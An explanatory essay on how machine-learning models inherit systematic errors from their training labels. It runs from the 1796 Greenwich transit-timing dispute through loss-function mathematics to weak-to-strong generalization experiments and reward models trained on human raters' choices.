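# When models learn the measurement process instead of the quantity it measures

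## What a training label records

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from examples that each pair an input with a recorded answer, called the label. The label for a protein's amino-acid sequence might be the structure that a crystallographer fitted to diffraction data, and the label for an X-ray might be a radiologist's report. The people training the model usually want it to learn the protein's actual shape or the patient's actual disease, but the training data contain only what an instrument, protocol or person recorded about it. If the recording is consistently wrong, the model can learn the error too, and the error is hard to notice because the records that people use to check the model also contain it.

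Astronomers met a version of this problem in the 1790s. Observers at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich timed when a star crossed the meridian, the north–south line through the sky overhead. The observatory set its clock by these times, and estimates of longitude depended on the clock. *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) describes the method. The telescope had five vertical wires in its field of view. As the star neared a wire, the observer glanced at the clock, began counting its one-second beats by ear, and noted how far the star was from the wire at the last beat before the crossing and the first beat after it. The observer converted the ratio of those distances into a fraction of a second, then averaged over the five wires. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, believed the result was accurate to about a tenth of a second. In January 1796 he dismissed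 his assistant, David Kinnebrook, whose times ran about 0.8 seconds later than his own.

Maskelyne blamed a confused method of observing. The Königsberg astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, who read of the affair some twenty years later, doubted that. He reasoned that Kinnebrook must have wanted to match his employer, so the difference between their recorded times was probably involuntary. Bessel then compared himself with his colleagues. One of them, Walbeck, recorded transits 1.041 seconds later than Bessel on average (Hoffmann 2007, *Constant differences*). Bessel thought that figure was uncertain by a few hundredths of a second at most. Astronomers came to call this kind of difference an observer's "personal equation". According to Museums Victoria, they tested observers often enough to calculate each one's habits, which were fairly consistent.

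Comparing two observers does not reveal which of them is right. Bessel acknowledged this in an 1823 letter, writing that he certainly did not observe correctly himself and that two of his three colleagues did not either. Measuring one person's error requires an independent record of the event. Rogers, in *On the Variability of Personal Equation in Transit Observations* (1869), made such a record using paper stars on steel wires, which a revolving cylinder carried past a fixed wire. Each star broke an electric circuit at the instant it passed the wire, and the observer pressed a key when he judged it to be passing. On 19 November 1867 Rogers was off by 0.118 seconds on average and his colleague Tomlinson by 0.096 seconds in the opposite direction, a gap of 0.214 seconds. Six days later Rogers's error had shrunk to 0.025 seconds and changed direction. He had looked up his earlier results in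 the meantime, and he came to suspect that merely knowing one's error tends to reduce it.

### Quantity, process and label

Suppose someone trained a model on Kinnebrook's logbook. The input would be a recording of the view through the telescope, with the clock audible, and the label would be the time Kinnebrook wrote down. The model would give times about 0.8 seconds later than a model trained on Maskelyne's logbook. Its training would still have succeeded in the sense that it would predict Kinnebrook's entries accurately.

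Four terms keep the parts of this case separate. The *input*, x, is what the model receives. The *quantity*, q, is what the labels are meant to record, here the moment when the star crossed the wire. The *measurement process* is everything that turns the quantity into a label: the telescope, the clock, the method and Kinnebrook himself. The *label*, y, is the recorded value, and it equals the quantity plus an error:

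y = q + e

(Where labels are categories, such as "tank" and "no tank", the plus sign is shorthand. An error then means that the recorded category differs from the true one.)

Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, object that much writing on machine learning starts from y and leaves q out. They first define the true relationship between inputs and outcomes, free of the faults of any collected data, and then treat the way people produce data as a separate source of uncertainty. They also reject the common view that the choice of model stops mattering once the model is flexible enough, because that view assumes error-free measurements of every relevant feature. A very flexible model can fit both q and e more closely, so flexibility does not protect against faulty records.

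### Why more data cures only one kind of error

The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, divides error into two parts by how it behaves over repeated measurements. *Systematic error* "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". *Random error* varies unpredictably, and the JCGM notes that people generally assume it averages zero. Bessel had drawn nearly the same distinction in a paper published in 1820. He wrote that random errors show up in the scatter of the observations, but that one can't infer the size of the systematic error from the size of that scatter, which means an observer's timings can agree closely and still be a full second late.

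The error in a label is e = s + r, where s is systematic and r is random. If an observer could time the same event n times, the average of the labels would be the true time q, plus s, plus a leftover random part of typical size σ/√n, where σ is the typical size of r in a single label. If σ is 0.3 seconds, averaging a hundred labels reduces the random part to 0.03 seconds, and averaging ten thousand reduces it to 0.003. Averaging does not reduce s, so a systematic error of 0.8 seconds remains 0.8 seconds. Training on many similar examples has much the same effect as averaging, so a model could time stars more steadily than Kinnebrook did and still be late by his full delay.

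Systematic errors need not be constant. Mollon and Perkins counted the final digits in the Greenwich records and found that Kinnebrook strongly tended to round to the nearest whole second. By the autumn of 1795 he was rounding most of his entries. They conclude that his times were not simply Maskelyne's times shifted by a fixed amount. When a crossing at 12.4 seconds is recorded as 12 and one at 12.6 as 13, the errors roughly cancel in an average over many stars. But a crossing at 12.4 gets the same error every time, so a model whose input shows the crossing time can learn to round.

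A label error is therefore harmless to a model only if it averages zero and the model cannot work it out from the input. An error that a given model can work out, at least in part, is a *predictable error*. Whether an error is predictable depends on what the input contains. For example, if Maskelyne and Kinnebrook had shared a logbook, a model given the observer's initials could have learned each man's habit separately. If the input gave no sign of who was on duty, the model could have learned only a blend of the two habits. The *inherited error* is the part of the label error that reappears in the trained model's outputs.

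### A wrong cue and a wrong label

People often confuse inherited error with a different fault, the *shortcut*. A model takes a shortcut when its labels are correct but it relies on an irrelevant cue in the input that happens to go with them. The usual illustration is a story about the US Army. In a popular version, researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. The network then correctly classifies all 100 photographs that the researchers had held back. But when the Pentagon tries it on its own photographs, it does no better than chance. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the empty ones on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

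The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which differ on the decade, the number of photographs, which set was sunny, and whether weather was involved. In the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's version, somebody had developed two rolls of film differently. None of the versions can be traced to a primary source. The story likely began with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting after a talk in the early 1960s that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed his guess, and the research he probably heard about used a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the pictures.

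Some models do learn real shortcuts. The same essay cites a 2019 comparison by Lapuschkin and colleagues in which one image classifier recognised horses by the copyright watermark on the photographs, while a neural network used the horse itself. The labels were correct in that case, since the pictures marked "horse" did show horses.

In another version of the tank story, the labels are at fault. A soldier sorts the photographs by hand, overlooks any tank in deep shadow, and marks those pictures "no tank". A network trained on his labels might respond to the right part of each picture, detect the tank, and still output "no tank" whenever the tank is in shadow. A heatmap of the pixels that influenced the output would expose a network that relies on a watermark, but here it would highlight the tank and look reassuring. Correctly labelled photographs from other days would reveal a network that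 had learned to detect the weather, and would help to retrain it. But more photographs sorted by the same soldier would not fix this error, even if they were taken in different weather, because he would overlook the same kind of tank again.

The two faults can also occur together. An observer's initials do not affect when a star crosses a wire, so a model that learned only the quantity would ignore them. But once the labels contain each observer's timing habit, the initials help predict the labels.

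### When the label is somebody's opinion

Some labels record human judgements. Most requests to a language model have no answer key, and no instrument measures whether an explanation is clear or a piece of advice is sound. A company that wants its model to give better answers therefore asks people, known as raters, to judge them, often by choosing the better of two. Training a language model this way takes far more judgements than people can supply, so the company trains a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers in line with the raters' choices, and uses those scores to train the language model. The quantity being measured is how good an answer is, and the label is the rater's choice. The measurement process includes the rater's instructions, knowledge, patience and taste. Sometimes another model replaces the human rater, and its tendencies affect the labels instead.

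A constant error would do little harm in this setting. A reward model that scored every answer one point too high would still rank the answers correctly. In an 1821 letter that Hoffmann quotes, the astronomer Nicolai made the equivalent point to Bessel, writing that an observer who is late by the same amount for every star does not spoil the results, as long as no second observer takes over partway through the series. Errors that vary with the input are harmful because they favor one kind of answer over another for reasons unrelated to quality.

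### Two functions and one test

A model trained on a set of labels might learn either of two functions. One maps the input to the quantity itself, such as when the star crossed or how good the answer is. The other maps the input to what the measurement process would have produced, such as the time Kinnebrook would have written down or the answer the rater would have picked. Training adjusts the model to reduce its disagreement with the labels, so the second function fits better wherever the two differ in a way the model can predict from its input. Where the difference is unpredictable noise, a model can do no better than learn the quantity.

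The usual way to check a model is to score it on labelled examples held back from training. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it cannot show which function the model has learned, because the same process produced the held-back labels and the training labels. Suppose Maskelyne's times were exactly right, and Kinnebrook's were 0.8 seconds late with a random scatter of 0.3 seconds. Model A gives the true time of each crossing, and Model B gives the time Kinnebrook would typically have written. The table shows the mean squared error of each, in seconds squared.

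| Model | Scored on Kinnebrook's held-back entries | Scored on the true times |
|---|---|---|
| A, gives the true time | 0.73 | 0 |
| B, gives Kinnebrook's typical time | 0.09 | 0.64 |

On the held-back entries, the perfect model looks eight times worse than the one that copies Kinnebrook. If he had been late for only one star in a hundred, and for a reason visible in the input, the scores would be about 0.096 for A and 0.090 for B. Few people would examine a gap that small, and those who did would pick B.

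In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) argues more broadly against relying on such scores. Two thermometers with learned calibrations could each pass the standard checks for low error on held-out data, well-calibrated confidence estimates and robustness to changes in the input, and still disagree by an amount that changes with the temperature. Žliobaitė proposes also requiring *measurement stability*, meaning that models from equally legitimate training runs should agree on the value of the same quantity. This requirement would detect the thermometers' disagreement but miss Kinnebrook's delay, since every model trained on his logbook could be late by the same 0.8 seconds.

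Telling the two functions apart requires at least a few cases where a slower or better process has established the quantity. A label from such a process is a *gold label*. Rogers's electric circuit supplied gold labels for his paper stars, but Mollon and Perkins had no external standard for the star times of 1796, so it is only an assumption that Maskelyne was the accurate one. For the quality of a written answer, the closest substitute for a gold label is usually a more careful judgement by a better-informed person, who may also have a personal equation.

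## Which labelling errors a model learns

A model trained on Kinnebrook's logbook would learn his 0.8-second delay but not his random scatter. A short calculation shows why, and it also applies to errors less regular than a fixed delay.

### The average label at each input

Models that predict numbers usually train on squared loss, which penalises the square of the difference between the model's output and the label. *Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of estimating a room's temperature from a set of unreliable readings. The estimate with the smallest average squared distance from the readings is their mean. The paper then shows that training a model amounts to solving this same problem separately for every input.

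Take one input x, and let m be the mean and v the variance of the labels that go with it. If the model outputs a, its average squared loss at x is

(a − m)² + v

The model has no influence on v, so its best output is m. The usual notation for this is E[y | x], the expected label given the input. Since every label is the quantity plus an error, y = q + e, the best output is

E[y | x] = E[q | x] + E[e | x]

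The first term is the quantity itself when the input determines it, and an average over the possible values when it doesn't. For example, many sharp photographs could produce the same low-resolution one, so a network trained with squared loss to sharpen pictures outputs a blurred average of them, even if its labels are perfect. Label errors affect only the second term, which is the average error among cases that look the same to the model.

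If that average is zero at every input, even very noisy labels don't change the best model. Lehtinen and colleagues trained image-cleaning networks on noisy targets and got almost the same quality as with clean ones (31.61 against 31.63 decibels, where higher is better). With a limited number of examples, the model still learns some of the noise. If the average error at an input is not zero, a sufficiently flexible model learns all of that average error.

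### Two instruments

Suppose the true value is 10 for every object in a dataset. Instrument A reads 2 too high and produced 60% of the labels. Instrument B reads correctly and produced the rest.

If the input shows which instrument took the reading, perhaps through a serial number in the file, the best model outputs 12 for A's cases and 10 for B's. If nothing in the input distinguishes them, it outputs 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 10 = 11.2 for every case. If the input gives only partial evidence, the output is 10 + 2p, where p is the probability, given the input, that the label came from A. For example, if a clue makes A 90% likely, the output is 11.8.

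The model that can identify the instrument scores better on the labels and worse on the truth:

| Model | Mean squared error on the labels | Mean squared error on the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Can tell A from B | 0 | 2.40 |
| Cannot tell A from B | 0.96 | 1.44 |

Both models are 1.2 too high on average. The second has the smaller squared error because it averages A's wrong readings with B's correct ones. But the first is exactly right on B's cases, so someone who trusts B would prefer it.

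A model may still be able to infer which instrument was used after the serial number is deleted from its input. Gruber and colleagues show that when a variable such as the annotator's identity is missing from the input, the best prediction averages over its possible values, weighted by how likely each one is given the rest of the input. If instrument A reads high and is in a hospital that mostly treats older patients, an older patient is more likely to have been measured by A, so the model's output rises with age for a reason unrelated to the quantity.

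The choice of loss also affects which errors a model learns. A model trained on absolute loss, which penalises the size of the difference without squaring it, learns the median label at each input instead of the mean. If the model can't tell which instrument produced each label, the median is 12, because A produced most of them. If A had produced only 40%, the median would have been 10 and the model would have learned no error. Lehtinen and colleagues used this property to remove random text printed over photographs. Squared loss pulled each pixel towards the average colour of the text, whereas absolute loss recovered the original colour, because most pixels kept that colour more than half the time. But absolute loss only helps when most labels are correct among cases that look alike.

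### Errors in categories

When labels are categories, the standard loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the label frequencies at each input. The model's top answer is then the most common label, so it is correct unless a wrong label is more common than the right one. Suppose annotators label a random 20% of handwritten 1s as 7. A well-trained model shown a clear 1 gives about 0.8 to "1" and 0.2 to "7", so its top answer is correct for every clear 1. If annotators mislabel 55% of the 1s this way, its top answer is wrong for every clear 1.

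The 50% threshold applies when every wrong label is the same digit. If annotators instead spread their errors evenly over the nine other digits, "1" remains the most common label until more than 90% of the labels are wrong.

These percentages have to hold among inputs that look alike, so a dataset's overall error rate can be a poor guide to them. Suppose a fifth of the 1s have a long stroke at the top, and annotators label all of those, and no other 1s, as 7s. The error rate across all 1s is still 20%, but it is 100% for 1s with the long stroke, and the model confidently classifies them as 7s. The soldier who overlooked tanks in shadow made the same kind of error. He could have labelled 95% of the photographs correctly and still trained a network to classify photographs of shadowed tanks as having no tank.

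Probabilities are more fragile than top answers. For two categories, 0 and 1, Gruber and colleagues derive

P(label is 1) = P(truth is 1) + P(false 1) − P(false 0)

where every probability is conditional on the input. The two kinds of error have to be equally likely at each input to cancel, and they seldom are, even when annotators make mistakes blindly. Suppose a scan implies a 5% chance of disease, and annotators flip 10% of all labels regardless of what the scan shows. The model learns 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, nearly three times the true risk. The flips do not cancel because there are far more healthy patients to mislabel as ill than ill patients to mislabel as healthy. Gruber and colleagues point out that a larger sample does not reduce this bias. "No disease" remains the top answer, so a test of accuracy would miss the problem, but a clinic that orders a second scan whenever the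 risk exceeds 10% would order many unnecessary ones.

Errors can also fail to average out at the ends of a numerical scale. Lehtinen and colleagues note that a saturated camera sensor cuts off part of the noise in bright areas, so the recorded values no longer average to the true brightness.

### A student that cannot copy everything

So far we have assumed that the model can output anything at each input. Real models are more limited, and sometimes a limit prevents them from learning an error. For example, Kinnebrook habitually rounded times to the nearest second. Plotted against the true time, his rounding error is a sawtooth that rises and falls once a second. A flexible network could learn this whole pattern, but a model that can only fit a straight line to his entries would miss nearly all of it and so be more accurate than his logbook.

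Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out this effect exactly for a simple class of models. A *weak supervisor*, which is a less capable model or other imperfect source, supplies the labels, and a *strong student*, a more capable model, trains on them. In the main case, the student fits the labels by least squares, using combinations of a fixed set of features. Li and Cai call it a projection student because this fit projects the labels onto the set of functions the student can produce.

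Any error the supervisor makes then splits into two parts. The student can reproduce one part exactly. The other part is orthogonal to everything the student can produce, meaning that its product with any such function averages zero, and least squares ignores it. If I stands for the mean square of the part the student can represent and O for the mean square of the part it cannot, then

supervisor's error = I + O

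student's error = A + I

A is the clean-label floor, the error the student would make even with perfect labels because there is also some of the truth it cannot learn. The student inherits all of I and none of O, so it beats its supervisor when O is larger than A.

Li and Cai illustrate this with two worlds. In both, the supervisors' mean squared error is 5 and the floor A is 2, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. A small example with a single supervisor gives the same numbers. Each input has two independent features, u and v, each equally often +1 or −1. The truth is 3u + √2·v, and the student can use only u. With perfect labels it would learn 3u and miss √2·v, for a squared error of 2.

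In the first world, the supervisor's error is u + 2v, which has a mean square of 1 + 4 = 5. The student learns 4u, which adds 1 to the floor of 2. In the second world, the error is 2u + v, which also has a mean square of 5, but the student learns 5u, which adds 4 to the floor.

| World | Supervisor's error | Error of a student that uses only u | Error of a student that uses u and v |
|---|---|---|---|
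| Error mostly in v | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Error mostly in u | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The last column extends their formula to a student that can represent everything. This student's floor is zero, and it copies the supervisor exactly, including its mistakes. Extra capability makes the student worse in the first world and better in the second. A more capable student can represent more of both the truth and the supervisor's errors, so the net effect depends on which of the two the weaker student was missing.

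A supervisor's accuracy therefore only weakly predicts how good its student will be. Li and Cai prove that, for a given supervisor error, the student's error can fall anywhere from a minimum, A, to A plus the supervisor's whole error, provided the student's features neither rule out the error nor cover everything. In their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 for one collection of supervisors with patterned errors, compared with 0.70 when the errors pointed in all directions equally. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors behave this way.

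The theory also covers only squared loss and linear learners, meaning learners for which training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the two trained models. A linear layer fitted on top of a frozen neural network qualifies. The theory covers ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the whole network, only where a linear approximation describes it well. For a large language model, the split into I and O is a useful way to think about an error, but nobody can compute it from these formulas.

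### What changes with the training

A model may not learn a pattern even if it can represent it. The amount of data, how training penalises complexity, when training stops and what the model has already learned all affect which patterns it learns.

More data helps a model learn fine patterns in both the truth and the errors. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse linear regression trained in small steps, one example at a time. The model first learns the strong directions, those in which the inputs vary most, and barely learns the weak ones. With more examples, it learns more directions. It therefore tends to learn an error early if the error affects every case or follows some prominent feature. An error confined to rare cases may look like noise until the dataset is large. Wu and colleagues also show how a student can outperform a teacher trained this way.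 The teacher's training leaves noise scattered over many weak directions, and the student filters out much of it, but this doesn't help with an error along a strong direction.

*Regularisation* adds a penalty that favours smaller or smoother outputs. A penalised student can still be linear in Li and Cai's sense, but the simple sum A + I no longer holds, because the supervisor's error can offset the student's own shrinkage. The student's error when trained on perfect labels is therefore not always the lowest error it can reach. In their smallest example, the truth is 1 and the penalty makes the student output half of whatever label it sees. Correct labels lead it to output 0.5, but if the supervisor wrongly answers 2, the student outputs the correct value of 1.

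Such a cancellation is luck, and Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove that tuning the penalty can't be relied on to produce one. Their teacher and student are both flexible curve-fitting methods with a smoothness penalty, and the teacher smooths too much by a fixed amount. They construct problems in which a student trained to match the teacher keeps an error above some constant, however much data the teacher had and however the student's penalty is set. A penalty on the student can smooth the curve further, but it can't restore detail that the teacher smoothed away. Their remedy is to have the teacher estimate the student's remaining errors instead of supplying answers to match. This works in their setting because the teacher can compare the student with original labels whose noise averages zero, so it isn't an option for someone who has only the teacher's outputs.

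Stopping training early looks more promising, because neural networks tend to fit correct labels before random wrong ones. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023) explain why in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*. During training, every example pushes the network's weights in some direction. If the network is learning to tell 1s from 7s, a 1 mislabelled as a 7 resembles the other 1s, so it pushes along roughly the same line as they do but the opposite way. The correctly labelled 1s have more effect at first because there are more of them. As the network fits them, their pushes weaken, and the wrong labels eventually start to influence what it learns. Error on correctly labelled test data falls at first and then rises, so stopping near the minimum avoids much of the damage. However, *Tackling Noisy Labels with Network Parameter Additive Decomposition* (2024)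 points out that a network can memorise some mislabelled examples even early in training.

Liu and colleagues assume that the wrong labels fall at random, are spread evenly over the other classes, and make up less than half of the total. The shadowed tanks break the first assumption because they are all labelled "no tank", which leaves no correctly labelled shadowed tanks to counteract the error. Well-lit tanks look somewhat similar and might counteract it, but only until the network learns to tell the two kinds apart. Early stopping can then help only if the network learns the error more slowly than the correct patterns. It also keeps the network from learning any correct patterns that take longer to learn.

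A pretrained student has already learned from other data, so it does not depend entirely on the new labels. It may, for instance, recognise a shadowed tank from other photographs. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, ask whether such knowledge is enough to overcome a supervisor's errors. In their model, a pretrained system mixes several hidden "concepts", or ways of answering, and the new task calls for a different mix. One method trains the learner on both the pretrained system's answers and a weak supervisor's labels for the new task, which gives a compromise between two biased sources. A second method shows the pretrained system some weakly labelled examples and asks it to write better labels. The examples help the system guess the intended concept, but in general it still gives some weight to the wrong ones.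 In this model, neither method converges on the right answer as the data grow.

Somerstep and colleagues also construct a procedure that does converge, but it needs both sources of data, and they describe it as idealised and possibly impractical. They acknowledge that in other theories, with different assumptions, a student can succeed by training on weak labels alone. Pretraining can therefore supply information that the labels lack, but whether ordinary training makes good use of it depends on the case. Pretraining could also make an error easier to learn, because a language model trained on a lot of text about what people like to hear may need few examples to learn a rater's taste.

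### Why the labels cannot settle the matter

None of this tells an outsider which part of a trained model's output is error. Take any function of the input, h. Add it to the quantity and subtract it from every error:

(q + h) + (e − h) = q + e

In the two-instrument case, labels of 12 from A and 10 from B are consistent with a true value of 10 if A reads 2 too high, 12 if B reads 2 too low, or 11 if A reads 1 too high and B reads 1 too low. The labels are the same in all three cases, so the trained model is too. Whether it has learned the quantity therefore depends on facts outside the dataset.

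Adding more annotators doesn't solve this, because, as Li and Cai show, comparing supervisors reveals nothing about an error they all share.

The ambiguity can affect the decision whether to train a student on a supervisor's answers. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which each of two supervisors gives the same answers to every input, and only the truth differs. Compared with using the first supervisor's answers directly, training a student on them raises the squared error by 1 in one world and lowers it by 3 in the other. For the second supervisor, these results are swapped between the worlds. Without any correct labels, even an unlimited supply of inputs cannot show which world is real, and any rule for deciding whether to train will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

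People who study human judgement face a version of this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to work out what the person values. The observer has to split the behaviour into a set of values and a "planner", which turns values into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any set of values fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who always picks the longer of two answers may value length, may value accuracy and mistake length for it, or may hate long answers and reliably act against their own wishes.

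Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also fails to identify their values. One explanation is that the person values exactly what they do and never errs. Another is that the person values nothing and acts by fixed habit. Both are likely to be simpler than a realistic account of human values and biases. Reversing both the values and the planner also gives an account about as simple as the original, but it implies that the person wants the opposite. The argument depends on a choice of "reasonable" language for measuring simplicity, which they concede has no agreed definition. Still, anyone who hopes that a preference for simple models will separate a rater's values from the rater's mistakes needs to show why it would.

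Labels alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased annotation, so correcting them requires an outside assumption. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) assumes, in one version, that the true rate of positive labels is the same in a protected group as in the whole population, and that the biased annotators stayed as close to the truth as their bias allowed. Under these assumptions, the true labelling is the observed one multiplied by a correction factor, and giving some examples more weight in training has the same effect as training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of inputs. But if the true rates do differ between the groups, the same correction introduces an error into labels that may have been accurate, and the error can't be detected from the labels.

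The claim that an instrument's noise averages to zero is also an assumption of this kind. It is often safe, because engineers know how the instrument works or have tested it against a standard. Such knowledge is much scarcer for human opinions. Gold labels determine h for the kinds of cases they cover.

### Conditions for inheritance

An error in the labels is likely to reappear in a trained model's outputs when these conditions hold:

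1. Among cases that look alike to the model, the errors lean in one direction instead of cancelling. For the top answer in a classification task, one wrong label has to be more common than the right one.
2. The input contains some sign of when the error occurs. Without one, the model can learn only a blend, such as 11.2 in the two-instrument case. An error that affects every case equally needs no sign.
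3. The model is able to represent the pattern that the error follows.
4. Training gets as far as that pattern, which takes enough examples and enough steps, and a penalty on complexity that doesn't suppress it.
5. Nothing else corrects the error, such as accurate labels for the same kind of case, relevant knowledge from pretraining or a sound assumption about how the labels go wrong.

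## Experiments that change the kind of error in the labels

If the theory is right, two sets of labels with the same accuracy can produce very different models, depending on whether the errors are random or predictable. Experimenters can test this by corrupting correct labels in different ways, so that they know which labels are wrong.

### Random and biased noise

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, measured how much random label error a neural network could tolerate. They kept every correctly labelled image in a dataset and added copies with randomly chosen labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for each correct one. At that level, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, because some random labels are right by chance, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random. A small image-recognition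 network trained on this mixture classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, which has photographs of ten kinds of object, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

The correct label was still the most common one in all of these mixtures. With 20 random labels per correct label, for example, a picture of a 1 had the label "1" about 14% of the time and each of the other nine labels about 9.5% of the time.

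Rolnick and colleagues then kept 20 noisy labels per correct one but increasingly concentrated the wrong labels on particular digits, until the most common wrong label was as common as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise for most of this range. When the two labels became equally common, it dropped from near 90% to roughly 50%, about what a model would score by guessing between them. It made little difference whether the wrong labels favoured digits that look alike. The experiment stopped there, but the theory implies that accuracy would fall towards zero if the wrong label became more common than the right one.

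The network also needed enough data to find the most common label. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved that, with unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy under uniform noise at any rate below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes.

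Neither result covers predictable errors within a class, such as mislabelling only the 1s with a long top stroke. In the lopsided experiment, the wrong label could depend on which digit the picture showed but not on anything else about the picture.

In one side experiment, the images themselves showed which labels were wrong. Rolnick and colleagues attached random labels to images of pure static and mixed them with the CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy on the real photographs did not fall, however much static they added. The network could tell static from photographs, so the wrong labels on the static did not affect its answers for the photographs. This separation was useful only because the network did not need to classify static.

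### A weak model as supervisor

Labellers rarely make mistakes at random. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the errors of a real but limited labeller by having small language models label data for larger ones. The researchers worked at OpenAI and wanted a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Their procedure had three steps:

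1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a larger model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They summarised each result as the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

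If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the correctly trained model, or 0.5. A student that does no better than its supervisor has recovered 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, which Burns and colleagues converted to two-choice questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10%.

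The "correct" labels in the reward-modelling task were people's actual choices between chatbot answers. A student with a perfect score would have learned the raters' preferences, including any systematic errors in them. The task can therefore measure how well a student avoids copying a small model's errors, but not whether it avoids copying a person's.

The students did copy some errors. In many cases, the student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have shared some wrong answers. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy tended to rise and then fall before it had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

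Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because the larger students had more capacity to copy and their training rewarded copying. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when data are limited. But each question had only two possible answers, so a student that disagreed with a wrong label was right. Larger students therefore did better on the questions their supervisor got wrong, and greater knowledge of the subject could explain this even if they had no difficulty copying errors.

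The students may also have had help from pretraining, since text from the internet contains many human answers to similar questions. To test this, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for newer vision models pretrained on unlabeled images. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The best student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so AlexNet's labels were enough to recover about 40% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the student's accuracy with correct labels. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without having seen anyone else's labels for the task.

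### Same accuracy, different errors

The appendix to the same paper compares kinds of error directly. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues took the internal features that a mid-sized language model computes for science questions and trained simple linear classifiers on them. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student was able to reproduce every one of the supervisor's answers. They then compared three sets of labels:

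| Labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own answers, which the student can reproduce exactly | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| Correct answers with random flips, at the same accuracy as the supervisor's | Much more accurate than its labels |
| The supervisor's answers with random flips added | Close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips |

The experiment in the last row tests both kinds of error in a single dataset. The student reproduced the supervisor's mistakes but not the random flips, as the theory of inherited error predicts for a student that can represent everything its supervisor can.

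In a second experiment, which used full language models, Burns and colleagues began with correct labels and flipped enough to match the error rate of a weak supervisor. In one version they flipped the labels of random examples, and in another they flipped those of the examples with the longest prompts. At a 30% error rate, the labels in the second version are wrong for the longest 30% of questions and right for the rest. Although the labels were equally accurate overall, students trained on random flips often kept improving throughout training, while students trained on a weak model's real errors tended to improve and then start copying the errors. The copying set in much faster when the errors followed prompt length.

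In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The average gap recovered fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. So a student that would otherwise outperform its supervisor can lose almost all of that advantage when the supervisor's answer is easy to predict. The test is artificial, however, because the student could read the answer in the question. With an ordinary question, a student would have to infer from the content how the supervisor was likely to get it wrong, and the test doesn't measure how hard that is.

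### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

Burns and colleagues also tried to reduce copying by changing the training objective. Ordinary training pulls the student towards the supervisor's label. Their *confidence loss* pulls it towards a mixture of that label and the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability of yes + α × student's rounded answer

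The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 while the student favours "yes", which counts as 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. Training then strengthens the student's "yes", whereas ordinary training would have pushed it towards "no".

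With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Most of the change came from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases the student matched the true answers more often than it matched its training labels.

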